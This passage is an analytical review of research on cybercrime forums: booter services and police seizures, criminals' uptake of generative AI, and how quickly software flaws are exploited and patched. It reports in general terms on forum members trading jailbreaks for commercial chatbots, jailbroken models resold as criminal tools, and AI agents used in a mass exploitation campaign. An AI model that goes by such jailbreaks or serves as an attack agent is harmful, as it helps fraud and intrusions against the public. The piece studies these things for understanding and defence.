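Members of misuse communities seem to rarely invent anything and to rely mostly on what engineers and security researchers made for other purposes. The servers that booters abuse run ordinary internet services, such as looking up website addresses or setting clocks. Companies use the same kind of traffic generator as booters to test how much load their own systems can take. When a member of the forum that Zhang and colleagues studied shared something, one of the gurus asked whether it was new or a copy from Milw0rm, a public archive of attack code. None of these researchers counted inventions, so this is an impression from examples.

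Mirai shows that an attack needs little that is new. It took over home cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords that their owners had never changed, and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one person's control. Its creators were in their early twenties, and one of them posted the source code on HackForums on 30 September 2016, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked the internet company Dyn and cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and other popular sites.

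Other methods spread more slowly. In early 2017, booters began to exploit LDAP, a service for looking things up in a company's directory, because it turned small requests into especially large replies. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on targets in China began using it about half a year later than attacks elsewhere. They don't explain the delay, though language barriers between criminal forums may have played a part. They also cite a study of PayPal's closure of accounts linked to vDOS, which found that only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, even though switching took little effort for a motivated customer.

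Mischinger and colleagues cite research showing that forum users often discuss a threat before security firms publish reports on it. But a firm may know about a threat for months before it publishes, so this comparison exaggerates any lead that misuse communities have over defenders.

### More talk, fewer victims

*See no evil, hear no evil?* (Yue, Wang and Hui, 2019) tested whether forum discussion leads to attacks by combining almost three million HackForums posts from 2007 to 2011 with worldwide data on denial-of-service attacks. It found that more discussion went with fewer victims.

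Yue and colleagues used port numbers to match posts to attacks. A port is a numbered channel that a computer reserves for one kind of traffic (web pages usually use port 80). In the type of attack they studied, the attacker asks to open thousands of connections while forging the sender's address. The victim's computer replies to the forged addresses, and some of the replies reach sensors that volunteers run for the Internet Storm Center, a monitoring group. From these replies, the researchers could count the victims on each port each day. For about 35,000 ports, they compared that count with the amount of discussion the day before about attacks on the same port.

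When discussion rose by 1%, victims fell by 0.032% to 0.122%, depending on the statistical method. Two more posts a day went with 700 to 2,600 fewer victims, out of a daily average of about 2.2 million. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched posts to the wrong ports, as it should if it is real. A large Russian forum, Antichat, showed a much weaker link in the same direction, and four other forums showed none.

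Research assistants judged 88% of the HackForums threads to be malicious in intent, but Yue and colleagues suggest that knowledge about attacks is also useful for defence, and that long discussions give potential victims more information they can use. Their content analysis partly supports this. The first mention of a botnet was associated with more victims, and follow-up discussion with fewer. They also estimated that a mention of either of two new botnets could add millions of victims a day. That is hard to believe when the average day had 2.2 million victims in total, and posts on the two botnets may have been too rare for a reliable estimate.

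The main result could also be explained by attackers switching ports. The study compares ports with one another on the same day, so if attackers moved from a widely discussed port to one that nobody was watching, discussion would appear to prevent attacks even though the total had not changed. The method also filters out anything that raises attacks on every port at once, so a beginner's guide that mentions no port number could recruit hundreds of attackers without affecting the estimate. The study is a good reason to doubt that every malicious thread causes harm, but it does not show that forums make the internet safer.

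### What police action did to attacks

Collier and colleagues used honeypots to measure the effect of police action. These computers pose as the badly configured servers that booters abuse, and they record each attempt to use them. The researchers modeled how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for periods when the real number was well below that. Five such periods, between 2016 and early 2019, lined up with known events. Vu and colleagues used a similar method, with four sources of attack data, to study two later waves of seizures.

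| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Where users went |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | Discord and Telegram channels, and a new forum with almost 800 members |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | Not traced |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay | New booters, within a couple of weeks |
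| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | Not traced |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | Mostly one surviving booter, which reached about 60% of the market |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most | Returning sites and new small booters |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear change | None | The same booters under new addresses |

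The first five figures may somewhat overstate what the police achieved, because the researchers found the drops first and then matched them to events. The effect of the HackForums closure is also hard to isolate, because in December 2016, while attacks were still low, police in more than a dozen countries arrested 34 people in a joint operation against booter users. Differences between countries strengthen the case that the interventions caused the drops. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the US and Germany but not significantly in Russia, where booter users had less to fear from Western police. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

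The HackForums result seems to conflict with that of Yue and colleagues, who questioned whether the closure was necessary and predicted that attacks would have fallen if the discussion of Mirai had continued. Both results could be right, because the booter section had become a leading place to buy attacks by 2016, and closing it removed a marketplace as well as a discussion. A ban on advertising might have achieved much of the same reduction, but HackForums introduced one at the same time, so the data can't separate the effect of the ban from that of the closure.

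*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that within three days of the 2018 seizures, one of the booters had a new address among the million most popular websites. The seizures of December 2022 hit about half of all booters, and 25 of the 48 seized services returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. The nine booters seized twice typically had a site running an hour after registering a new address, which Vu and colleagues take as a sign that operators had become better prepared. But the median total time offline was 42 hours in the second wave, more than twice that of the first.

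Customers adapted much more slowly than operators. The reopened sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, and about three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited a seized site tried no other. Attacks still recovered, because new small services opened and the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Even the six weeks may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four data sources showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there were no seizures.

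Google adverts worked about as well while they ran, and cost much less. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK addresses stopped growing while those on the US kept rising, but UK growth resumed within a few months of the adverts ending.

Police applied what they learned from these measurements in their 2022 campaign, which brought back the adverts and added fake booter sites that warned anyone who registered. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, most of them within roughly a week. Police took four years to adopt the new approach to seizures, while a booter operator usually took a day or two to respond to it. But police had to test the services, collect evidence and coordinate across several countries, whereas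 the operator only had to register a new address.

### How members cope with a closure

When a forum closes, members can lose their contacts, their reputations and any guides kept on the site. Kwon, Priniski and colleagues (2017), in *Crisis and Collective Problem Solving in Dark Web*, studied a forum on the Tor network while two criminal marketplaces were shutting down. The related *Black-Hat Hackers' Crisis Information Processing in the Darknet* found that members mostly responded sensibly, passing on security advice, news of other markets and alternative ways to trade. Hostility and suspicion also worsened. Some members were hardly affected because the community consisted of loosely connected groups.

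The drug market AlphaBay closed in July 2017. According to *Knowledge Sharing Network in a Community of Illicit Practice*, the network of people talking to one another on a Reddit board devoted to the market grew during the shutdown and came to rely more on a few central members, some of them newly prominent. This reliance may be efficient in an emergency, but it also gives police a short list of people to watch or impersonate.

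A closure can even leave a market stronger. Ladegaard's *Open Secrecy* describes how traders adopted a new way to prove their identities after the FBI shut the drug market Silk Road in October 2013. A seller could move to another site and show buyers that he was the same person without revealing his real name. This let traders move in large numbers, and new websites spread information about where to go. The market was then spread across several sites, so no single seizure could have the same effect again.

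Verifying sellers doesn't tell members who runs the site. BreachForums, a forum for stolen data, has returned several times after closures, and each time members have had to ask whether it was real, and so a police target, or a police trap. According to *2025*, the security firm DarkOwl's review of the year, each version was more fragmented and less trusted than the one before. Police action against XSS, the vetted Russian-language forum, also sent members looking for somewhere safer. Many chose Dark Forums, which by the end of the year had gone through changes of management, technical failures and new web addresses.

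## Forum records since 2022: how criminals took up generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, giving members of misuse communities a powerful new tool on the same day as everyone else. That date makes it easier to say how long criminal use took to spread than for most criminal methods, which have no public starting date. Forum records show what members did with ChatGPT over the next three years.

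Three studies from 2026 use such records. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge archive of open forums. Dupont and colleagues used Flare's collection, which also covers closed forums. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues studied Dread, a Reddit-like discussion site on the Tor network.

| Study | Forums | Period | Material |
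|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Open forums in CrimeBB | November 2022 to December 2025, with an update to July 2026 | 97,895 threads containing an AI-related keyword; 3,203 in the sample for close reading |
| Dupont and colleagues | 21 forums, open and closed | January to July 2025 | 12,707 threads from a search on malicious AI; 163 kept, with 1,661 contributors |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Nine fraud-related communities on Dread | February 2018 to January 2026 | 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments; 1,102 of these mention AI |

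Many of the 97,895 threads probably have little to do with AI, because the keywords included "model" and "prompt". Hughes and colleagues used a language model to pick out the threads about programming or hacking with AI's help. It picked 2,603, or 2.7%, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. These threads alone would have given a misleading picture, because they were selected only for programming and hacking. So Hughes and colleagues added 600 threads from random samples, which showed that other uses, such as spam and money-making schemes, were far more common.

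Dupont and colleagues discarded nearly 99% of the threads their search returned. They left out discussions of automated cryptocurrency trading, bare lists of free AI tools and anything about making sexual images. The last exclusion removed the kind of misuse where Medeiros and colleagues had found that teaching mattered.

### Quick interest, little teaching

Members started talking about AI quickly. On Dread, mentions rose from one or two a month before ChatGPT to more than 25 a month afterwards. On the open forums, Hughes and colleagues found an early wave of threads about AI-written articles and the future of search engines. Threads about jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, picked up a few months later. The numbers stayed modest, with none of the 11 AI topics that the researchers' software identified drawing more than 100 threads in any month. But the software failed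 to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on one site's AI boards, so the real figures are higher.

Some exclusive forums took longer to give AI its own section. Exploit.in opened one in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, after members asked for it. One of them wrote, "We are lagging behind, comrades."

Forum members rarely found anything new themselves. Hughes and colleagues came across no credible account of someone using AI to discover a vulnerability or to make malware much better. Members exchange jailbreaks and consider some models harder to misuse than others. They also pick up ideas from outside the forums. In July 2025, a member of XSS linked to an academic paper on jailbreaking that had appeared only the month before, though Dupont and colleagues don't report that anyone used it.

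Hughes and colleagues found that forum members shared jailbreaks and recipes for making money but otherwise did very little to teach one another how to write good prompts for criminal work, unlike members of communities that make AI art. Experienced members told beginners to learn programming first, because otherwise they wouldn't know which part of the code had broken or what to ask the chatbot. When one member posted a tutorial on using AI to disguise malware, another joked that a security analyst would need only an hour to deal with the result.

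AI coding tools therefore mostly helped people who could already program, which weakens the claim that they quickly turn beginners into attackers. Chatbots also don't replace the company a forum offers. Several members complained about AI-written replies because they had come to talk to people.

### The market for criminal chatbots

People selling AI tools for crime moved faster than people teaching others to use them. According to Hughes and colleagues, in 2023 Zilong Lin and colleagues examined 212 services that offered language models for criminal use, and found that they ran on only eight models. Lin's team gained access to some of the services and used them to generate malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. The code included basic working attacks, though both the models and their safeguards have changed a great deal since then. Because the services relied on so few models,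 a handful of developers could, at least in principle, have disrupted most of the market. The booter market was similarly concentrated, with a few suppliers carrying out attacks for many shopfronts.

By 2025 many criminal AI products were on the market, but only a few were discussed often. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 of them in 50 conversations. WormGPT came up in 13 conversations, FraudGPT in nine and DarkGPT in eight, and none of the other 24 came up more than three times. Ordinary commercial and open models attracted more attention. ChatGPT appeared in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal tools, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. The pattern was similar on Dread, where Sundriyal and colleagues found 375 matches for ChatGPT and 109 for five criminal chatbots combined.

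Experienced members often dismissed the criminal products as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots sold at a higher price. When the apparent developers of one widely publicised product closed it, they said that it was only an unrestricted chatbot running on a freely available model, and that anyone could do as well or better with a jailbroken ChatGPT. Some buyers also worried that a seller might be running a police trap, or might have built in a way to take whatever customers stole.

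This looks like the market for lemons that Herley and Florêncio described, in which buyers can't check quality and so distrust everyone. Advertising is cheap in such a market, so the number of products is a poor guide to how many people use them. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024, but Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, based on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon. Both could be right if the number of sellers kept growing while buyers lost interest.

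New products have kept appearing. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes an uncensored chatbot on the dark web that researchers first identified in 2025. *Подписка 8 долларов* ("An 8-dollar subscription"; Antipov, August 2026) describes hackers selling AI attack tools by subscription. Such a low price suggests either that the tools cost very little to run or that the sellers have trouble finding customers.

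### Fraud, spam and bots

AI caught on where criminals were already producing text and images in bulk. Hughes and colleagues found most of the uptake in schemes that earn a tiny amount per item and so depend on volume, such as websites filled with articles to attract advertising money, networks of fake social media accounts, and hastily assembled e-books. Even in these schemes, forum members described a lot of manual work, such as editing the text so that Google wouldn't lower the site's ranking.

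The number of threads about AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be a sign of success, because members stopped discussing the method once it worked. They explain the decline in talk of criminal chatbots in nearly the opposite way, saying that members tried the chatbots and were disappointed. Both explanations are plausible, but they make thread counts a poor measure of adoption, since a count can fall whether a method is widely used or abandoned. Researchers have to read the threads to find out which happened.

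Romance scammers also used AI to chat with more victims at once, clone voices and make fake photographs. Some complained that business was getting worse because lonely people were talking to chatbots instead and the remaining targets had grown suspicious of anything that seemed automated. One forum member reckoned that if 5,000 others tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. A few scammers went back to giving victims personal attention and charged more for it.

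There was much less evidence of AI in the technical side of crime. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that would run a botnet or a booter, although much of that work could in theory be automated. Programming seldom held these businesses back, since forum members could already get ready-made scripts that were free or very cheap.

Dupont and colleagues, whose sample included closed forums, also found more inventive uses in fraud than in malware. Forum members discussed using AI to rehearse a deception before trying it on a company, to suggest arguments to call-centre scammers in real time, and to negotiate with ransomware victims. The researchers rated 31.9% of the conversations as technically advanced, so the sample was not limited to beginners, but they concluded that criminals' use of AI in the first half of 2025 was still experimental curiosity, with a small core of innovators.

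### Early and late steps of a fraud

Dread has separate communities for hacking tools, stolen card numbers, forged identities and money laundering, all of which a fraudster may need. Sundriyal and colleagues arranged nine of these communities into six steps and counted the posts and comments that matched any of 32 AI-related expressions.

| Step in a fraud | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | Share of all posts and comments |
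|---|---|---|---|
| Building technical ability | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen data | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Sharing techniques | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

They concluded that criminals used AI in the early steps and barely used it in the late ones. The first mention of AI in the community for carrying out frauds came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came in February 2025, 27 months after the release.

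Most of this concentration comes from /d/hacking, the only community in the first step. Without it, AI appears in only slightly more of the posts and comments about the early steps (0.14%) than of those about the late ones (0.11%). Relative to how much they wrote, forgers mentioned AI slightly more often than people sharing fraud techniques.

The 18-month delay rests on three mentions and the 27-month delay on five. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months from ChatGPT's release to the end of the data, the first would come after month 18 about one time in seven, so the 18-month delay could easily be chance. Five random mentions would all fall after month 27 only about twice in a thousand tries, so chance is a much worse explanation for the longer delay. But forum records may miss earlier use, because a launderer who has ChatGPT write a letter to his bank has no particular reason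 to tell a forum about it.

Membership patterns are better evidence that knowledge moves slowly between the steps. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted about only one step. The overlap between accounts that discussed forgery and accounts that discussed carrying out frauds was only about a fifth of what their general level of activity would predict. The 8.8% of accounts that took part in three or more steps wrote 48.4% of the content. A method could spread through /d/hacking in an evening and still depend on a few very active people to carry it to other steps.

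Victims' complaints suggest that AI had reached the late steps by 2025, even if posts on Dread don't show it. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud that year, with reported losses above $893 million. Victims can be wrong about whether a voice or photograph was fake, but probably not nearly all of them were. The fraudsters either weren't on Dread or didn't talk about their tools there.

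### How long a jailbreak lasts

Forum members had some early success with jailbreaks, but jailbreaking then became much harder. According to Hughes and colleagues, members complained from late 2024 that working jailbreaks were difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. In 2026 the methods they exchanged became more elaborate. Many had also turned to models they could download and run on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working. These models were slower, needed expensive hardware and were generally less capable.

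Hughes and colleagues took this as strong evidence that safeguards slow criminals down, a conclusion they found surprising for a paper critical of the AI industry. A determined attacker can still get through, but a business that relies on a jailbreak is hard to grow because its owner has to replace the jailbreak every week.

The complaints are a biased sample, though. AI companies can read the forums too, so public jailbreaks are likely to stop working quickly, while someone with a private jailbreak has no reason to complain. The evidence shows that safeguards work against people who depend on forums, who are probably most of the people who misuse AI but not the most capable ones.

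Sexual images of real people offer a rough comparison of misuse with and without strong safeguards. In 2023, a forum member was charging $1 a picture to make them, so there were customers who couldn't easily do it themselves. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, would make such images with very few restrictions, and users made so many that there were calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking forum sellers' prices to measure how well safeguards work. That seems a good idea, since prices are easier to check than forum members' boasts about what they can do.

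Misuse communities also find it harder to keep what they learn because a saved jailbreak for a company's chatbot usually stops working within weeks, while a guide to resetting a password can stay useful for years. Some forum members said that relying on AI was making them worse programmers. Members complained about an ageing membership, AI-written posts published to earn reputation, and falling traffic, which some attributed to Google's AI summaries.

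### Did criminals learn faster than defenders?

None of the three studies measures defenders, so they can't show whether criminals learned faster than defenders, but they do allow a comparison with ordinary businesses. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members began using Claude for programming in large numbers from January 2026, about the same time as the software industry. Members mostly used it for the same routine coding and had the same trouble maintaining code they didn't understand. On this evidence, criminals took up AI at roughly the same pace as ordinary businesses.

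Some forum members thought defenders had adopted AI first. In January 2025, a member of XSS remarked that attackers had always been a step ahead but were now slightly behind, because the security firm CrowdStrike was already using AI to analyse threats. This is one person's impression, but it is the opposite of what security professionals usually say about themselves.

The popular claim holds up best for how quickly news of a tool spread, which took days or months. It holds up worst for criminal use of the tool, where the gains were narrow after three years. The forums depended heavily on outsiders to find methods. Short jailbreaks may be an exception, though only for the few days they last.

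### What public forums leave out

Skilled criminals may keep their best work off the forums, even the closed ones. Many conversations have also moved elsewhere. Sandle (2026), in *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream*, linked criminals' growing use of Telegram to police pressure and a wish for speed and convenience. None of the three studies analysed Telegram channels in any depth.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if some group had made a real breakthrough, members would soon be selling tools, guides or services based on it on the big forums, as happened with booters. They found no such trade. This is a good argument for tools that take skill to build, but it is weaker for AI because anyone can buy the best tools. When forum members asked for AI agents that could browse websites like a human, others told them to use ordinary companies' products. A criminal who subscribes to a commercial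 coding assistant has nothing to buy from another criminal, except perhaps a cheaper account, and there was a lively trade in those. One seller on Exploit.in wanted $80 for a Google account whose AI subscription normally cost $250 a month.

The studies may also have looked at the wrong communities. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the real innovation could be happening among AI enthusiasts who share prompts and retrained models, rather than on traditional hacker forums. People who make abusive images already work this way.

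Timing is a bigger weakness. Dupont and colleagues' data stop in July 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026. Even the update by Hughes and colleagues ends on 10 July 2026, and AI companies have released much stronger models since then. In the update, the number of threads with one of the keywords, which had taken three years to reach 97,895, rose to 175,290 in seven months, although changes in what the archive collected could explain part of the rise. Hughes and colleagues read only 575 of the threads closely for the update. They found more scams involving fake access to Claude, more requests for reusable instructions for AI agents, and many people who had finished an AI-built project and couldn't make money from it.

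### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Police and government reports describe a much larger change than the forum studies do. INTERPOL (2026) reported in August that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa, based on a survey of 36 countries. It also described African police forces' readiness for AI as alarmingly low, so many of the agencies surveyed may have had no reliable way to tell whether a fraudulent message came from a chatbot. "Enabling" could cover anything from a translated email to a fully automated scam.

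Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism* (2026) likewise described the EU's most threatening criminal networks using AI to expand their operations and reduce their risk. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported that criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists all continued to build AI into their work in 2025. Both findings are consistent with the forum studies, which also found AI increasing the scale of existing crimes.

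Security firms report the largest numbers. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. That is nearly 60 times the total number of posts and comments, on all subjects, in the Dread study. A count that high probably includes many repeated adverts and chat messages, and it comes from a company that sells protection.

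Two other reports fit the academic findings better. In October, Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI-as-a-service* that criminals have been sharing tools, prompts and access to AI rather than developing models. In June, Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* that the security firm Sophos had found forum members worrying that AI would take their work. Hughes and colleagues had noticed the same anxiety growing from the middle of 2025.

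Criminals have long sold the passwords and files that malware copies from infected computers, but buyers had to search through them for anything valuable. *Cybercrime forums now sell victims' profiles, not just their passwords* (BagheeraAltered, November 2026) describes a service advertised on forums that adds a description of each computer's apparent owner and workplace. Buyers can ask in ordinary language for the kind of victim they want, such as a clinic's reception desk or the home computer of someone who works for a defence contractor. The security firm Hudson Rock checked several of the listings and found the same computers in its own database, so at least some of the goods were real. Customers can use the service without working out how to apply AI to stolen data themselves, as its operators had to.

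## Timing data: from a known flaw to its use and its repair

Software flaws provide better timing data than forum threads do. A patch, the update that repairs a flaw, has a release date. Investigators can often work out when somebody first exploited the flaw, and scanning tools record when an organisation installed the patch.

Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw it fixes, although some studies start counting when the flaw becomes public. Time to repair is the number of days an organisation takes to install the patch after finding the flaw in its systems.

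### Time to exploit since 2018

Mandiant, Google's incident-investigation firm, has published average times to exploit for several periods. These averages appear across Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* and prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

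| Period | Mean time to exploit (days) |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| To early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's latest annual report, describes this as routine (Kutscher, 2026).

The averages depend heavily on how outliers are treated, though. According to prog.world, Mandiant left 15 of the 138 flaws out of its 2023 figure because the attacks on them came unusually late. With those 15 included, the mean is 47 days instead of 5. The fall from 32 days is therefore meaningful only if Mandiant excluded outliers from the earlier years in the same way.

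Part of the fall also comes from a growing share of zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers use before a patch is public. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that zero-days made up 97 of the 138 flaws in 2023, or 70%, compared with about 62% in the two years before. Attackers who use a zero-day have usually found the flaw, bought it or heard about it privately. The negative averages therefore have more to do with finding methods than with how fast public knowledge spreads.

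The other 41 flaws are a better test of copying, because attackers could learn about them from the patch. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers used 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. This is fast, but attackers took more than a month to use the other 44%.

These percentages leave out the flaws that nobody attacked. Mandiant knew of no real attacks on 72% of the 2023 flaws that had a public exploit, meaning a working method of attack that anyone could download. Skill seems to matter more than publicity. Attackers used a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin the day after an exploit appeared, but took almost three months to use one in Fortinet's network devices. Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but the Fortinet flaw was much harder to use reliably, so written instructions were not enough, as Kenney found with bomb-making.

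Undetected attacks make the measured times too long. Intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for 393 days on average, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of the first break-in is gone by the time anyone investigates. Better detection also distorts the trend, because catching more zero-days lowers the reported average even if attackers haven't changed. CPO Magazine reports that many first-attack dates are only estimates, since victims often give just the month or quarter.

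Mandiant also found that the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's software as it does so, which means the two groups made their deal before the attack. The drop therefore probably doesn't reflect faster learning. Such hand-overs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

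### How long repair takes

The best-known repair figures come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by the US telecoms company Verizon. They cover the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of flaws that attackers have already used. The median time to full repair was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the data cover more than 13,000 organisations, and the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

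If organisations finished repairing only 26% of the flaws, the median repair time for all flaws can't be 43 days, because more than half of them were still open. The 43-day figure probably covers only completed repairs, so it makes defenders look faster than they were.

The security firm Qualys supplied Verizon with repair records, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's own median of 9 days from detection to closure. The median held steady in 2025 because it describes the middle of the distribution, while the slowest repairs were getting worse. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected installations were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million installations, had no repair in prospect. The workload had also grown from 68.7 million installations to 527.3 million in four years.

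*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a third median, 87 days, from the financial research company Moody's. Much of the difference between such figures probably comes from what they count. If a company patches 95 of its 100 machines within a week and the last five after three months, its typical repair time per machine is under a week, but the flaw as a whole takes three months to repair.

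### The margin in 2025

The margin is the time to repair minus the time to exploit. Verizon's repair time and Mandiant's time to exploit give a margin of 32 − (−1) = 33 days for 2024 and 43 − (−7) = 50 days for 2025. Slower repair accounts for 11 days of the 17-day increase, and earlier attacks account for six. Using Qualys's median instead gives a margin of 16 days, and using Moody's gives 94. All of these margins favour the attackers, but their size depends heavily on the measure used.

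The subtraction also mixes a mean with a median. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, but Verizon counts from the day an organisation detects the flaw, so any delay in detection would make the true gap longer.

A bigger problem works in the other direction, because the time to exploit runs to the first known attack anywhere in the world, while the repair time describes a typical organisation. Most organisations that haven't patched by day 43 have probably not been attacked through that flaw. A fair comparison would be between the typical attacker and the typical defender, but nobody records when the typical attacker learns to use a flaw. The 50 days are better understood as the time a typical organisation is exposed to at least one capable attacker.

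Most of the gap comes from delay in acting on what defenders already know. For seven of the 50 days, no patch exists. For the other 43, the patch is available and the organisation knows it is needed, so faster warnings would do little to shorten this period. On the adoption curves described earlier, defenders are held back more by a low growth rate than by a late start.

Installing a patch can be slow for good reasons. A faulty update can stop a hospital's or a factory's systems, so staff test it first. Abbasi mentions approval steps and fixed periods when staff may make changes. Mandiant's executive edition describes network devices that organisations can't patch because they have forgotten they installed them. Other devices have to stay running, so it is hard to find a time to update them.

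Some organisations do much better with the same information. In 2025, Qualys's customers patched 63.7 million installations before CISA had listed the flaws, 30% more than the year before. Abbasi says the organisations that patched early had the same warnings as other defenders but were better at deciding which flaws were urgent. But the workload grew faster, so the share repaired early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools can't close the gap and that only automated repair will. That may be right, though Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

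Sharing could help more with the seven days before the patch if the first victim of a secret attack quickly warned others, or if defenders had early access to AI models that find flaws.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI probably explains little of the margin in 2025. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the strongest hacking models came out. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes AI speeding up attacks "from months to hours", but the report itself found that attackers mostly used AI to build malware for well-known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved uncommon techniques.

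In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit that uses it, two skills that people often confuse.

The evidence was clear on building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

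The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging how serious a flaw was, which saves human time.

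Attackers have started to use these skills too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Google may have stopped the planned attack by finding the exploit first. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects have traditionally kept a flaw quiet until the patch is ready, which works less well if an agent can reconstruct the flaw from traces in the public code.

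*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the venture capital firm a16z, describes a campaign that the security firm GreyNoise documented. On 31 August, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack a widely used print-management server, using two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into the first real victim in under four hours. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, and half of the victims were schools. The person used a cheap model that anyone can download. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch would patch too late to stop an attack like this, although one case can't show how common such attacks are.

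Broader figures for 2026 are less conclusive. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). This would be a large increase on the 29% that Mandiant found for already patched flaws in 2023. But if Rapid7 also counts zero-days, the comparable share for 2023 is about 79% (97 zero-days and about 12 other flaws out of 138), and there is no increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

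### Whether repair has kept up

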